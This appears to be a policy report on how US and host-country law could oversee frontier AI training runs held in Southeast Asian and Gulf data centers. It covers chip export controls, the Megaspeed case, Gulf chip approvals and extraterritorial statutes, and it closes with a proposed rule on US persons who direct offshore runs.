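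Malaysia's government is considering a law to monitor data centers' operations, including how they use advanced chips. Johari expects applicants for new sites to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips they will bring in, but he did not mention customers' names. These disclosures would give Malaysia a list of places where a large training run is possible.

### Singapore

Few of the Nvidia chips that Singapore companies buy enter Singapore. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) cites a minister's statement in February 2025 that products delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The other products billed to Singapore companies were not shipped into the country, so customs officers see little of this trade, and prosecutors have pursued cases over false paperwork.

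The main case began with an anonymous tip about Dell and Super Micro servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, which Singapore companies received and then exported to Malaysia. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), three executives of a group called Aperia allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Police seized about S$1 million and barred the owner of a house worth about S$55 million from selling it.

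On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, a company director, in connection with 917 servers that two companies had acquired from Aperia. He faces 41 charges, each carrying up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. Six companies also face charges. The charges have not been proven in court.

The alleged crime is deceiving a supplier, so prosecutors do not have to show that a chip reached China or that anyone broke an American rule. This makes the law easy to use against a buyer who lies. But a company that bought servers after telling the supplier it would rent them to Alibaba would not have committed this offense.

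Singapore's statements about foreign export controls fit this practice. In 2025, the minister promised to investigate companies that used deception to evade controls they were subject to, and to act "in accordance with Singapore laws." *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two ministries said they "do not condone" companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. That falls short of a promise to enforce those laws. The ministries also wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to advanced chips, and *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports the same request from Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development.

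Singapore will also start to license data centers, for unrelated reasons. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. The bill creates two licenses, which Lee (2026) describes in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. A data center whose computing equipment uses at least 3 megawatts will need a license with energy-efficiency standards. At 10 megawatts it will need a second license, which covers physical security, cybersecurity and recovery from failures. Large cloud providers will need the second license too. The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

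Nearly every site suited to frontier training would need at least the first license. At Epoch AI's estimated ratio of computing to power for DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, 3 megawatts supplies about 3,700 H100-equivalents, less than half of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs to finish within a year. The regulator will therefore have some power over the operators of such sites, but the government's stated aims are security, resilience and energy use, and do not include checking what customers train. Operators of the larger sites must report certain cybersecurity incidents, which could incidentally help a foreign safety regulator because these might include the theft of a customer's weights. The authorities are still working out the details.

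### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand and Indonesia have done much less in public. Thailand's Department of Foreign Trade administers a 2019 law on trade in items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Indonesia has long lacked a single statute of this kind and relies mainly on customs and general trade law. Neither government appears to have brought a case over AI chips, as Singapore has, or to have advised operators in response to the November rule, as Malaysia has.

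Thailand has shown that it can block new data centers for domestic reasons. In 2026 it froze approvals for new projects while it developed national standards. Lee describes the freeze as one of several national responses to pressure on electricity, water and land. Because the freeze applies only to new projects, it would not have affected the existing Thai cluster that Moonshot allegedly used.

In Indonesia, U.S. pressure ended Moonshot's $150 million deal without any visible help from the Indonesian government. The U.S. blacklist mistakenly places PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian company, under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the company neither exists nor operates there, so Malaysia's advice to landlords will have little effect on it.

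### The Megaspeed case

Investigations in three countries center on Megaspeed, which started in 2015 as a Singapore company called 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites Bloomberg's report that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and that it became the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. A B300 with its share of other equipment costs about $67,000, based on four-fifths of the all-in cost implied by Epoch AI's figures. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy about 68,000 chips, which could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 85 days. Megaspeed probably bought many older chips, so this is only a guide to the scale.

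Megaspeed allegedly sent chips to China. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the American investigation to 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an inspection.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, five related companies and an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by U.S. export controls, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not state in the listing that a diversion occurred.

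The other allegation is that Alibaba remotely used chips that stayed in Malaysia. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the conglomerate YTL. The blacklisted Alibaba subsidiary also had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Garekar writes that such arrangements were legal until the November rule, but BIS disputes this.

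Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. No government has published a finding that the company diverted chips. The U.S. also suspects a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of being a Chinese spy. China called the spying claims "groundless," according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore investigated Huang over possible offenses in Singapore, but not for espionage.

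Speedmatrix broke Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act if, as alleged, it sent chips out of the country after July 2025 without a permit. The other allegation is that it kept the chips in Johor and ran them for Alibaba, and Johari could not name a law against that.

Even the first allegation is hard for a host country to prove alone. "We cannot simply accuse," Johari said, and asked to see shipping manifests. Singapore's government sought records about Super Micro for its own 2025 investigation, and complained that it "received limited information or assistance" from the United States. Sellers and investigators in the United States hold much of the evidence about who ordered a server and what they told the supplier, so a host that wants to prosecute may need more American help than it gets.

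### Shipping and renting

| Country | Main law and agency | What the state has done | Does it police renting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act and Customs Act; trade ministry and customs | Required permits for chips leaving the country; opened checks on Speedmatrix | No, but it advises operators not to serve seven named companies |
| Singapore | Fraud and money-laundering law; police | Charged five people and six companies | Only if someone lies to get the deal |
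| Thailand | 2019 law on weapons-related trade; Department of Foreign Trade | Froze approvals for new data centers, for other reasons | No sign of it |
| Indonesia | Customs and general trade law | No known case over AI chips | No sign of it |

Malaysia's advice about the seven companies comes closest to policing rentals, because it lists companies that operators should not serve. But if Alibaba rented chips through a new company, that company would not be on the list. Garekar notes that data centers in Singapore will have to examine the direct and indirect ownership of their customers, which would identify such a company if they do it well. However, the American rule imposes this duty, and the American government would punish data centers that failed to meet it.

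### Tenants, lenders and the supply of chips

Malaysia has a lot to lose by driving data center customers away. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that data centers and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 percent of the national total. Data centers made up 0.4 percent in 2021. People in the industry told Teoh that about half the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. Jobs also depend on this business. A project manager who left a China-linked data center in Johor in October told Mustaffa that he might now have to change industries. Singapore faces the same pressure, and members of its parliament asked whether even the licensing bill would send investment to neighboring countries.

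Losing the supply of chips would be worse, because a new data center without them has nothing to rent out. Days before the American rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia. One banker said that no lender would finance a company under American investigation. YTL Power, the parent of YTL's data center business, lost an eighth of its market value that week. The American threat of import restrictions adds to the pressure. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

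Supporters of using this leverage can point to how quickly Malaysia moved. In 14 days, it went from saying that Speedmatrix was not under investigation to advising every operator to shut the company out, without any change in Malaysian law. The 2025 permit rule also followed pressure from Washington.

Advice and press statements may do little to enforce the restrictions. More than a year after the permit rule began, Johari said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants, and the country does not require the customer records that might help produce such evidence. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Megaspeed was still building a large data center in the Malaysian district of Kota Tinggi in October 2026.

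Both readings are partly right, since the pressure has affected companies more than governments. Bankers, landlords and investors reacted within days because their own money was at risk, while Malaysia's ministry mostly passed on the American message. Such pressure may be enough to isolate a company on a list, but it would achieve much less where someone has to inspect a cluster to find out what a customer is doing with it.

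### An American safety duty in Johor

If a San Francisco developer rented 100,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysian officials would have nothing to enforce. The chips would not move, so the permit rule would not apply. Nobody would need to make a false customs declaration, and the developer would not be on a blacklist. The data center operator would probably welcome the developer, now that Chinese tenants are risky.

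If the FRONTIER Act became law and the developer ignored an order to stop training, the U.S. government would have to ask Malaysia for help. It would probably do so through mutual legal assistance, in which one country gathers evidence or freezes property for another's criminal case. Countries often refuse such requests when the conduct would not be a crime at home, and none of the four countries appears to have a law against continuing a training run after a regulator has ordered a halt. California would have an even weaker claim under SB 53, because that law's penalties are civil. A request could also take longer than the 145-day run. None of these governments has announced an agreement to enforce another country's AI safety duties.

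Singapore's fraud law might offer a way around this problem. If an American chip license required the signed customer statements described earlier, a developer that hid a stop order to rent a cluster in Singapore would have deceived a local operator to obtain a service. Police could arguably treat that like the alleged false statements to Dell and Super Micro, without enforcing an American safety rule directly. They would still have trouble reaching executives in San Francisco, but the operator would have good grounds to end the lease.

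The United States could also threaten to withhold chips, as it has over Chinese access. That threat would be hard to take seriously if an American company had only failed to file a report with California. It would be more credible if the federal government had ordered a halt to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Malaysia might act on such an order at least as fast as it did on Megaspeed. But Malaysia would be acting as a favor, and an operator that kept the machines running would not obviously have broken Malaysian law.

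## The Gulf states: conditions attached to large data center projects

The United States has negotiated over AI chips with the governments of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and with a few companies that those governments back. With so few parties involved, Washington can obtain a safety condition, or trade one away, more easily than in Malaysia, which has 117 approved data center projects. None of the terms published so far would require anyone to tell Washington that an American developer had begun a large training run.

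### The projects

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts. Fast Company Middle East cites an estimate by the RAND analyst Lennart Heim that this could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each B200 is counted as 2.5 H100s, that is about twice the computing power that all countries other than the United States and China have today.

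The Emirati AI company G42 is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase will be a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's partners in it include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models, so much of its capacity may go to inference.

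Little of this capacity is operating yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data center company, Khazna, has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to commission them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 megawatts in 2026. Even 200 megawatts would be enough for a frontier run. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of power to chips, it could power about 96,000 GB300s, which would finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 60 days. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna is also due to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman.

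The war with Iran has changed the plan for the remaining 4 gigawatts. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts U.S. troops and has come under attack. Sources told The Straits Times the Emirates would probably spread later phases over several locations and might put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia's projects belong mainly to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and the oil company Aramco. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts Aramco's stake at 49 percent. Three 2026 reports from the business publication MEED show that Humain's announced capacity is far ahead of its construction: *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre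 campus infrastructure*.

| Project | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 | Owner or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First 200 MW in commissioning | G42 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | Humain and DataVolt |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender | Humain |
| Humain's largest campus | 6 GW | Infrastructure contractor chosen | Humain |

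The first part of Oxagon should open in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *沙特主权财富基金PIF旗下Humain启动百兆瓦级数据中心建设* (2026). Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reports that DataVolt, a Saudi data center company, hopes to sell computing power from the area to foreign customers.

Humain's financing shows how early the work is. In November 2026, a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Most of the loan is for grid connections for 1 gigawatt, and the rest is for chips that use about 25 megawatts. If those chips are GB300s, there would be about 12,000 of them, which is still enough to reach California's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

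### The terms of the chip approvals

The Emirati terms began with the May 2025 agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers." Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The two governments also promised to improve know-your-customer checks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. The announcement did not set a percentage for the American share.

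Fast Company Middle East cites the White House as saying that the United Arab Emirates promised in return to invest in American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. The Straits Times reports that the country also agreed to cut AI ties with China.

The Commerce Department approved the first large chip sales to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, enough to complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 165 days. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies at the time. The Middle East Institute's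 *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called this mandate vague and urged the department to publish the details.

Eight months later, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the main Emirati buyers. Its rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on July 10. It lets three groups receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a license:

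- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Other companies in the Emirates can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that MGX itself is not on the list. Saudi Arabia received no comparable treatment, so Humain still needs licenses.

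G42 and Core42 have to reapply if they do not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Whether such a sale would be enough depends on whether BIS looks at ownership, place of incorporation or both.

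| Term | Applies to | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for U.S. hyperscalers and approved providers | Abu Dhabi campus | The principle, without percentages |
| Customer checks | Abu Dhabi campus | The promise, without the procedures |
| Matching investment in U.S. data centers | The Emirates | A White House summary |
| An end to AI ties with China | The Emirates | Press reports |
| Security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain | Their existence, without the contents |
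| Chips without a license | The three groups above | The full rule |

### Easier to attach, easier to bargain away

A few state-backed companies own the large data centers in the Gulf. The United States approved their chips in named batches and could write a safety condition into one agreement with each company. In Southeast Asia, a new condition has to cover every company involved in a cluster, which may include a landlord, a cloud company and a reseller, and many of the chips there arrived without a U.S. license.

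If the Commerce Department wanted to know about every training run above 10^26 FLOP, it could add a reporting clause to Humain's next chip license and require the same clause of G42 as a condition of staying on the list after April 2027. Enforcement would also be simpler than in Johor, because an Emirati government that had agreed to the clause could instruct G42 directly, and the US government would not need to ask a foreign court to recognize an American safety rule.

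The July rule shows the weakness of this arrangement. In November 2025, G42 needed a license with reporting requirements to receive chips. By July 2026, it could receive new chips without a license. BIS justified the change partly by the Emirates' export controls, but it also cited the country's help in the war against Iran and investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. In each negotiation, the two governments would have to weigh a reporting duty on training runs against military cooperation and investment.

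Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that licenses for G42 had been contentious inside the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the new system left no room for that debate. Officials could object or ask for another condition each time a license came up, and the new system removes most of those chances.

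Private interests may also have played a part. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. This does not prove that the payments influenced the rule. But a few officials can remove a condition without a vote in Congress, so it is more exposed to such influence than a statute.

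Conditions are easier to drop when they are secret. If the November 2025 approvals required G42 to name its large customers, and the department later dropped that requirement, people outside the two governments and the company might not find out. Publishing the terms would make such a change visible and show other operators what they would have to accept.

Core42 believes the July rule will strengthen security rather than weaken it, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. This view has some merit, because approved companies can lose that status and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. The rule also preserves controls based on how a buyer uses a chip, so G42 would probably still need a license under the November 2026 remote access rule to rent a large cluster to Alibaba.

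### How far American control extends

The case for American control rests first on the operators, since U.S. courts can compel Oracle or Microsoft even when the machines are in Abu Dhabi. American authorities could also compel G42 if it were organized under U.S. law. A second source of control is that Emirati companies need more American chips. The Emirati government also has a reason to avoid a serious dispute, since American sanctions could reach much of the Emirates' $1 trillion of investments.

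Brookings makes the case for caution. It compares dependence on foreign hosts, the source of the leverage described earlier, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that the United States might take on new military commitments to defend training clusters abroad. It also argues that no agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety. The paper does not estimate how likely these risks are, but it is the first in a series that will try to. Google's charitable arm, whose parent company is on the July list, helps fund the project.

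Outright seizure seems unlikely because the Emirates would gain chips that soon become outdated and lose both the supply of new ones and their standing as a safe place to invest. Pressure is more plausible: a government that wanted early access to a model, or wanted a rival's lease ended, could delay a permit or a power connection without giving the real reason. The national security adviser controls the campus's builder, which makes such pressure easier to apply and harder for outsiders to detect.

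Investment gives the Gulf hosts a second form of influence. Brookings notes that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have used sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure, and MGX joined funding rounds for both OpenAI and xAI in late 2024. A developer that needs several billion dollars for its next cluster has a reason to listen when a large investor suggests building it in Abu Dhabi, even though a minority shareholder cannot order it to move a training run. If the same investor also helps finance the developer's American sites, the developer would find it hard to cut ties over a dispute in the Gulf.

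The two arguments mostly concern different dangers. American operators and chip supplies are a strong defense against a host that openly defies Washington, but a much weaker one when the host, the operator and the developer all want the run to continue, because then nobody with direct knowledge has a reason to report it. Dispersing the Abu Dhabi campus could make outside checks even harder. An assessor would have more sites to visit and could have difficulty getting access to a mountain facility that also held military data.

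### The California company in the Gulf

The terms that keep Chinese companies out of the Gulf make it attractive to a San Francisco developer. The Abu Dhabi campus exists largely to serve American companies, and export-control checks would not exclude them.

No published term would require anyone to report an American developer's training run. If the developer rented from Oracle, the 2024 cloud proposal would exempt it as an American customer, even if BIS brought the proposal into force. If it rented from Core42, the July rule would require records of chip shipments but no information about what the chips compute. OpenAI would have even less to disclose, since it can receive its own chips in the Emirates without a license.

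The July rule's end-user requirement would tell BIS little about training runs. Chips are exempt from licensing only if every "end user" is on the list, and *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check all of them, not just the buyer. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list. If renting a chip made a company its end user, Core42 could not supply Anthropic from license-free chips without BIS's approval. But BIS has long treated the operator as the chip's user, and the list covers end users located in the Emirates, so a developer working from San Francisco probably would not count. Even if it did, BIS would learn the customer's name but not the date or size of a run.

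BIS could realistically learn of a large training run only through the secret reporting requirements. These might oblige G42 and Humain to list their large customers, as BIS requires for H200 sales to China. BIS would know that a large run was possible if the list included American customers and the number of chips each one rented. To learn that a run had started, it would also need prompt reports of how much computing each customer did.

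In October 2026, Humain announced 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Fifty megawatts is enough to power about 24,000 GB300s, which could pass 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. The customer may be a cloud company or may want the chips only to answer users' queries. If it is a developer planning a frontier training run, the US government would have to learn about the run from the customer or from terms that the public cannot read.

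## Controls on what a country's own nationals do abroad

The United States could depend less on Gulf and Southeast Asian governments by regulating the developer and its staff instead of the data center. It already regulates what its nationals do abroad in areas such as weapons, nuclear power, investment and bribery.

### Weapons programs and chip plants

BIS forbids U.S. persons to "support" certain foreign activities without a license, even if they export nothing. These activities include making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and working for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (15 CFR 744.6) defines support to include "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such an activity, so an American engineer could break the rule just by giving advice. Under the Export Control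 Reform Act, a willful violator faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

The rule used to cover only activities related to weapons of mass destruction, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022). In October 2022, BIS extended it to advanced chip production in China. The extension applied even when U.S. export controls did not cover the equipment, so an American technician needed a license to repair a foreign-made machine at an advanced Chinese plant.

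Companies reacted within a week. The Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop research work immediately, according to Gordon (2022) in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its U.S.-based staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Three American toolmakers began withdrawing employees from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* reports that YMTC asked its own American employees to leave. Several of its core American engineers had resigned, according to TrendForce (2022).

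The rule did less to stop the work. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was listed as American in the company's annual report for 2022 and as Chinese in the one for 2024, according to Yicai Global. Two other American executives gave up technical posts at AMEC but stayed with the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. AMEC's revenue grew 43.9 percent in the first half of 2025, Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes the overall results of U.S. chip controls as mixed, because the controls also sped up China's effort to make its own chips and tools.

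The American employees and suppliers obeyed quickly, but the Chinese companies could replace them over time. A San Francisco developer would have much more trouble replacing its Americans, because they include the people who decide to start the run and most of those who know how to carry it out.

BIS has applied the rule to AI training in one situation. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that a U.S. person may need a license for work that may help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies only if the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so an American who helped Alibaba train a shopping assistant would not need a license. The statement does not cover training for companies headquartered in the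 United States.

BIS probably could not extend this rule to safety duties unless Congress passed a new statute. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to control the activities of U.S. persons "wherever located," but only in relation to listed subjects such as weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. BIS covered chip plants by finding that advanced chips could support weapons programs. A commercial model that an American company trains in Abu Dhabi has a weaker connection to those subjects.

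### Help for foreign nuclear programs

The Energy Department's rule, 10 CFR Part 810, restricts assistance to nuclear programs abroad. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people and companies subject to U.S. jurisdiction need authorization to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States. Part 810 also covers work by subsidiaries and contractors that these people and companies control, and transfers of nonpublic nuclear technology.

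The best-known prosecution is that of Allen Ho, a naturalized U.S. citizen who recruited American nuclear experts to help a Chinese state-owned power company. In 2017 a court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine (Department of Justice, *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*). He had faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine (King's College London, *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*). CNN (2017) called the charge rare.

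For decades the department was unsure whether it could also impose civil fines. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Issues Final Rule for Civil Penalties Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2023) explains that Congress authorized them in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and that the procedure for imposing them took effect in February 2023. Pillsbury put the maximum fine at $112,131 for each day of a continuing violation.

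Part 810 gives Americans a general authorization to send less sensitive nuclear technology to countries on a Department of Energy list, without individual approval. The department added the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, according to its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*. An AI rule could use a similar list, with lighter duties for runs in countries that agree to admit inspectors.

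### Investment, sanctions and bribery

Since January 2, 2025, U.S. outbound investment rules have prohibited U.S. persons from making some investments in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum computing and AI, and have required them to notify the Treasury Department of others. The AI restrictions depend partly on how much computation is used to train a model. For example, a U.S. person generally may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

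These rules are a useful model because they cover subsidiaries and intermediaries. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains that U.S. persons have duties concerning the foreign entities they control. U.S. persons also may not knowingly direct a foreigner to make certain investments that would be illegal for an American.

President Biden created the outbound investment program under emergency powers in 2023. Congress wrote it into law in December 2025 by passing the COINS Act as part of the annual defense bill (Steptoe, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*). The Treasury must issue new or updated rules by March 13, 2027, and Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) reports that these will cover more countries and technologies. The existing rules remain in effect until then (HSF Kramer, *Codifying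 the Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026). Congress also authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) compares this with about $45 million for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. A nationality rule for AI would probably cost far less to run, since very few companies can afford a frontier training run.

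U.S. sanctions forbid U.S. persons from dealing with listed people, companies or countries. The sanctions on Cuba and Iran also cover foreign subsidiaries that Americans own or control. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American citizens and companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere. In 2020 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion to authorities in several countries over bribes to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi, and its Malaysian subsidiary pleaded guilty. But enforcement depends on the administration. President Trump paused new bribery investigations in February 2025, and prosecutors resumed them that June under narrower guidelines.

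| Rule | Trigger | Persons covered | Maximum penalty | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 CFR 744.6 | Supporting weapons programs, military intelligence or advanced chip plants in certain countries | U.S. persons | 20 years in prison; civil fine of about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value | Americans stopped work at Chinese chip makers within days |
| 10 CFR Part 810 | Helping to produce special nuclear material abroad | People and companies under U.S. jurisdiction | Usually ten years in prison; $112,131 a day in civil fines (2023) | Rare prosecutions |
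| Outbound investment rules | Investing in certain Chinese technology companies | U.S. persons, with duties for foreign entities they control | 20 years in prison; civil fine of at least twice the transaction's value | Apparently no public penalty yet |
| Sanctions | Dealing with a listed person or country | U.S. persons, and some foreign subsidiaries | Same as for outbound investment in most programs | Frequent civil penalties |
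| Anti-bribery law | Bribing a foreign official | U.S. citizens and companies, among others | Five years in prison; $2 million per violation for a company, or twice the gain | Many cases, some above $1 billion |

### When a U.S. statute applies abroad

Congress may regulate Americans anywhere, but courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court revived this presumption in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991) (Vázquez 2016, *Out-Beale-ing Beale*). It held that federal civil rights law did not protect a U.S. citizen working in Saudi Arabia who had accused his American employer of discrimination. Congress amended the law later that year to cover U.S. citizens who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies that Americans control.

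In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors sued under U.S. securities law over shares they had bought in Australia. Some of the alleged misstatements came from Florida. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the law to apply, because the law focuses on where people buy and sell securities. Norton Rose Fulbright's *US courts retreat from applying major federal statutes to extraterritorial activity* quotes Justice Scalia's remark that the presumption against applying U.S. statutes abroad would be "a craven watchdog" if it gave way whenever a case involved some domestic activity.

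In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a racketeering case, the Supreme Court set out a two-step test that federal courts have used ever since, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. A court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it does not, the court asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case, the Supreme Court added that harmful effects in the United States cannot substitute for that conduct.

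If a statute on AI training did not mention foreign runs, a judge would have to decide which conduct was central to it. A run in Abu Dhabi would be foreign conduct if the computation was central, but domestic if the central conduct was the decision to start the run and that decision was made in San Francisco. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* criticizes this test for giving judges so much discretion.

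The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce," but that phrase may not be enough to make it apply abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1991 and 2010 that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the United States. The bill's registration and reporting duties would probably still apply, because company staff would carry them out in the United States. A developer would have a better argument against an order to stop machines in Abu Dhabi, although the government could reply that the order controls what the engineers in San Francisco do.

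Congress can avoid the dispute by stating in the statute that it applies abroad. Clopton gives a clear example from the federal war crimes law, which applies "whether inside or outside the United States." California's courts apply a similar presumption to state statutes, so SB 53 would also be safer with such a phrase.

### A rule for training

A statute could prohibit U.S. persons from knowingly directing, funding or supplying staff for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, inside or outside the United States, unless the developer has met the federal training-stage duties. Current AI bills place duties mainly on the developer. This rule would also bind the individuals and other companies that make an offshore run possible.

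| Element | Possible content | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Deciding to start a run, or having the power to stop it | Ban on directing foreigners' investments |
| Funding | Paying at least a tenth of the run's cost | Outbound investment rules |
| Supplying staff | Employing or lending the people who design and operate the run | "Any contract, service, or employment" in 744.6 |
| Notice | The size, site, operator and start date, before training begins | The Biden-era reports on planned training |
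| Foreign entities | A parent company answers for any entity it controls | Outbound investment rules; Part 810 |
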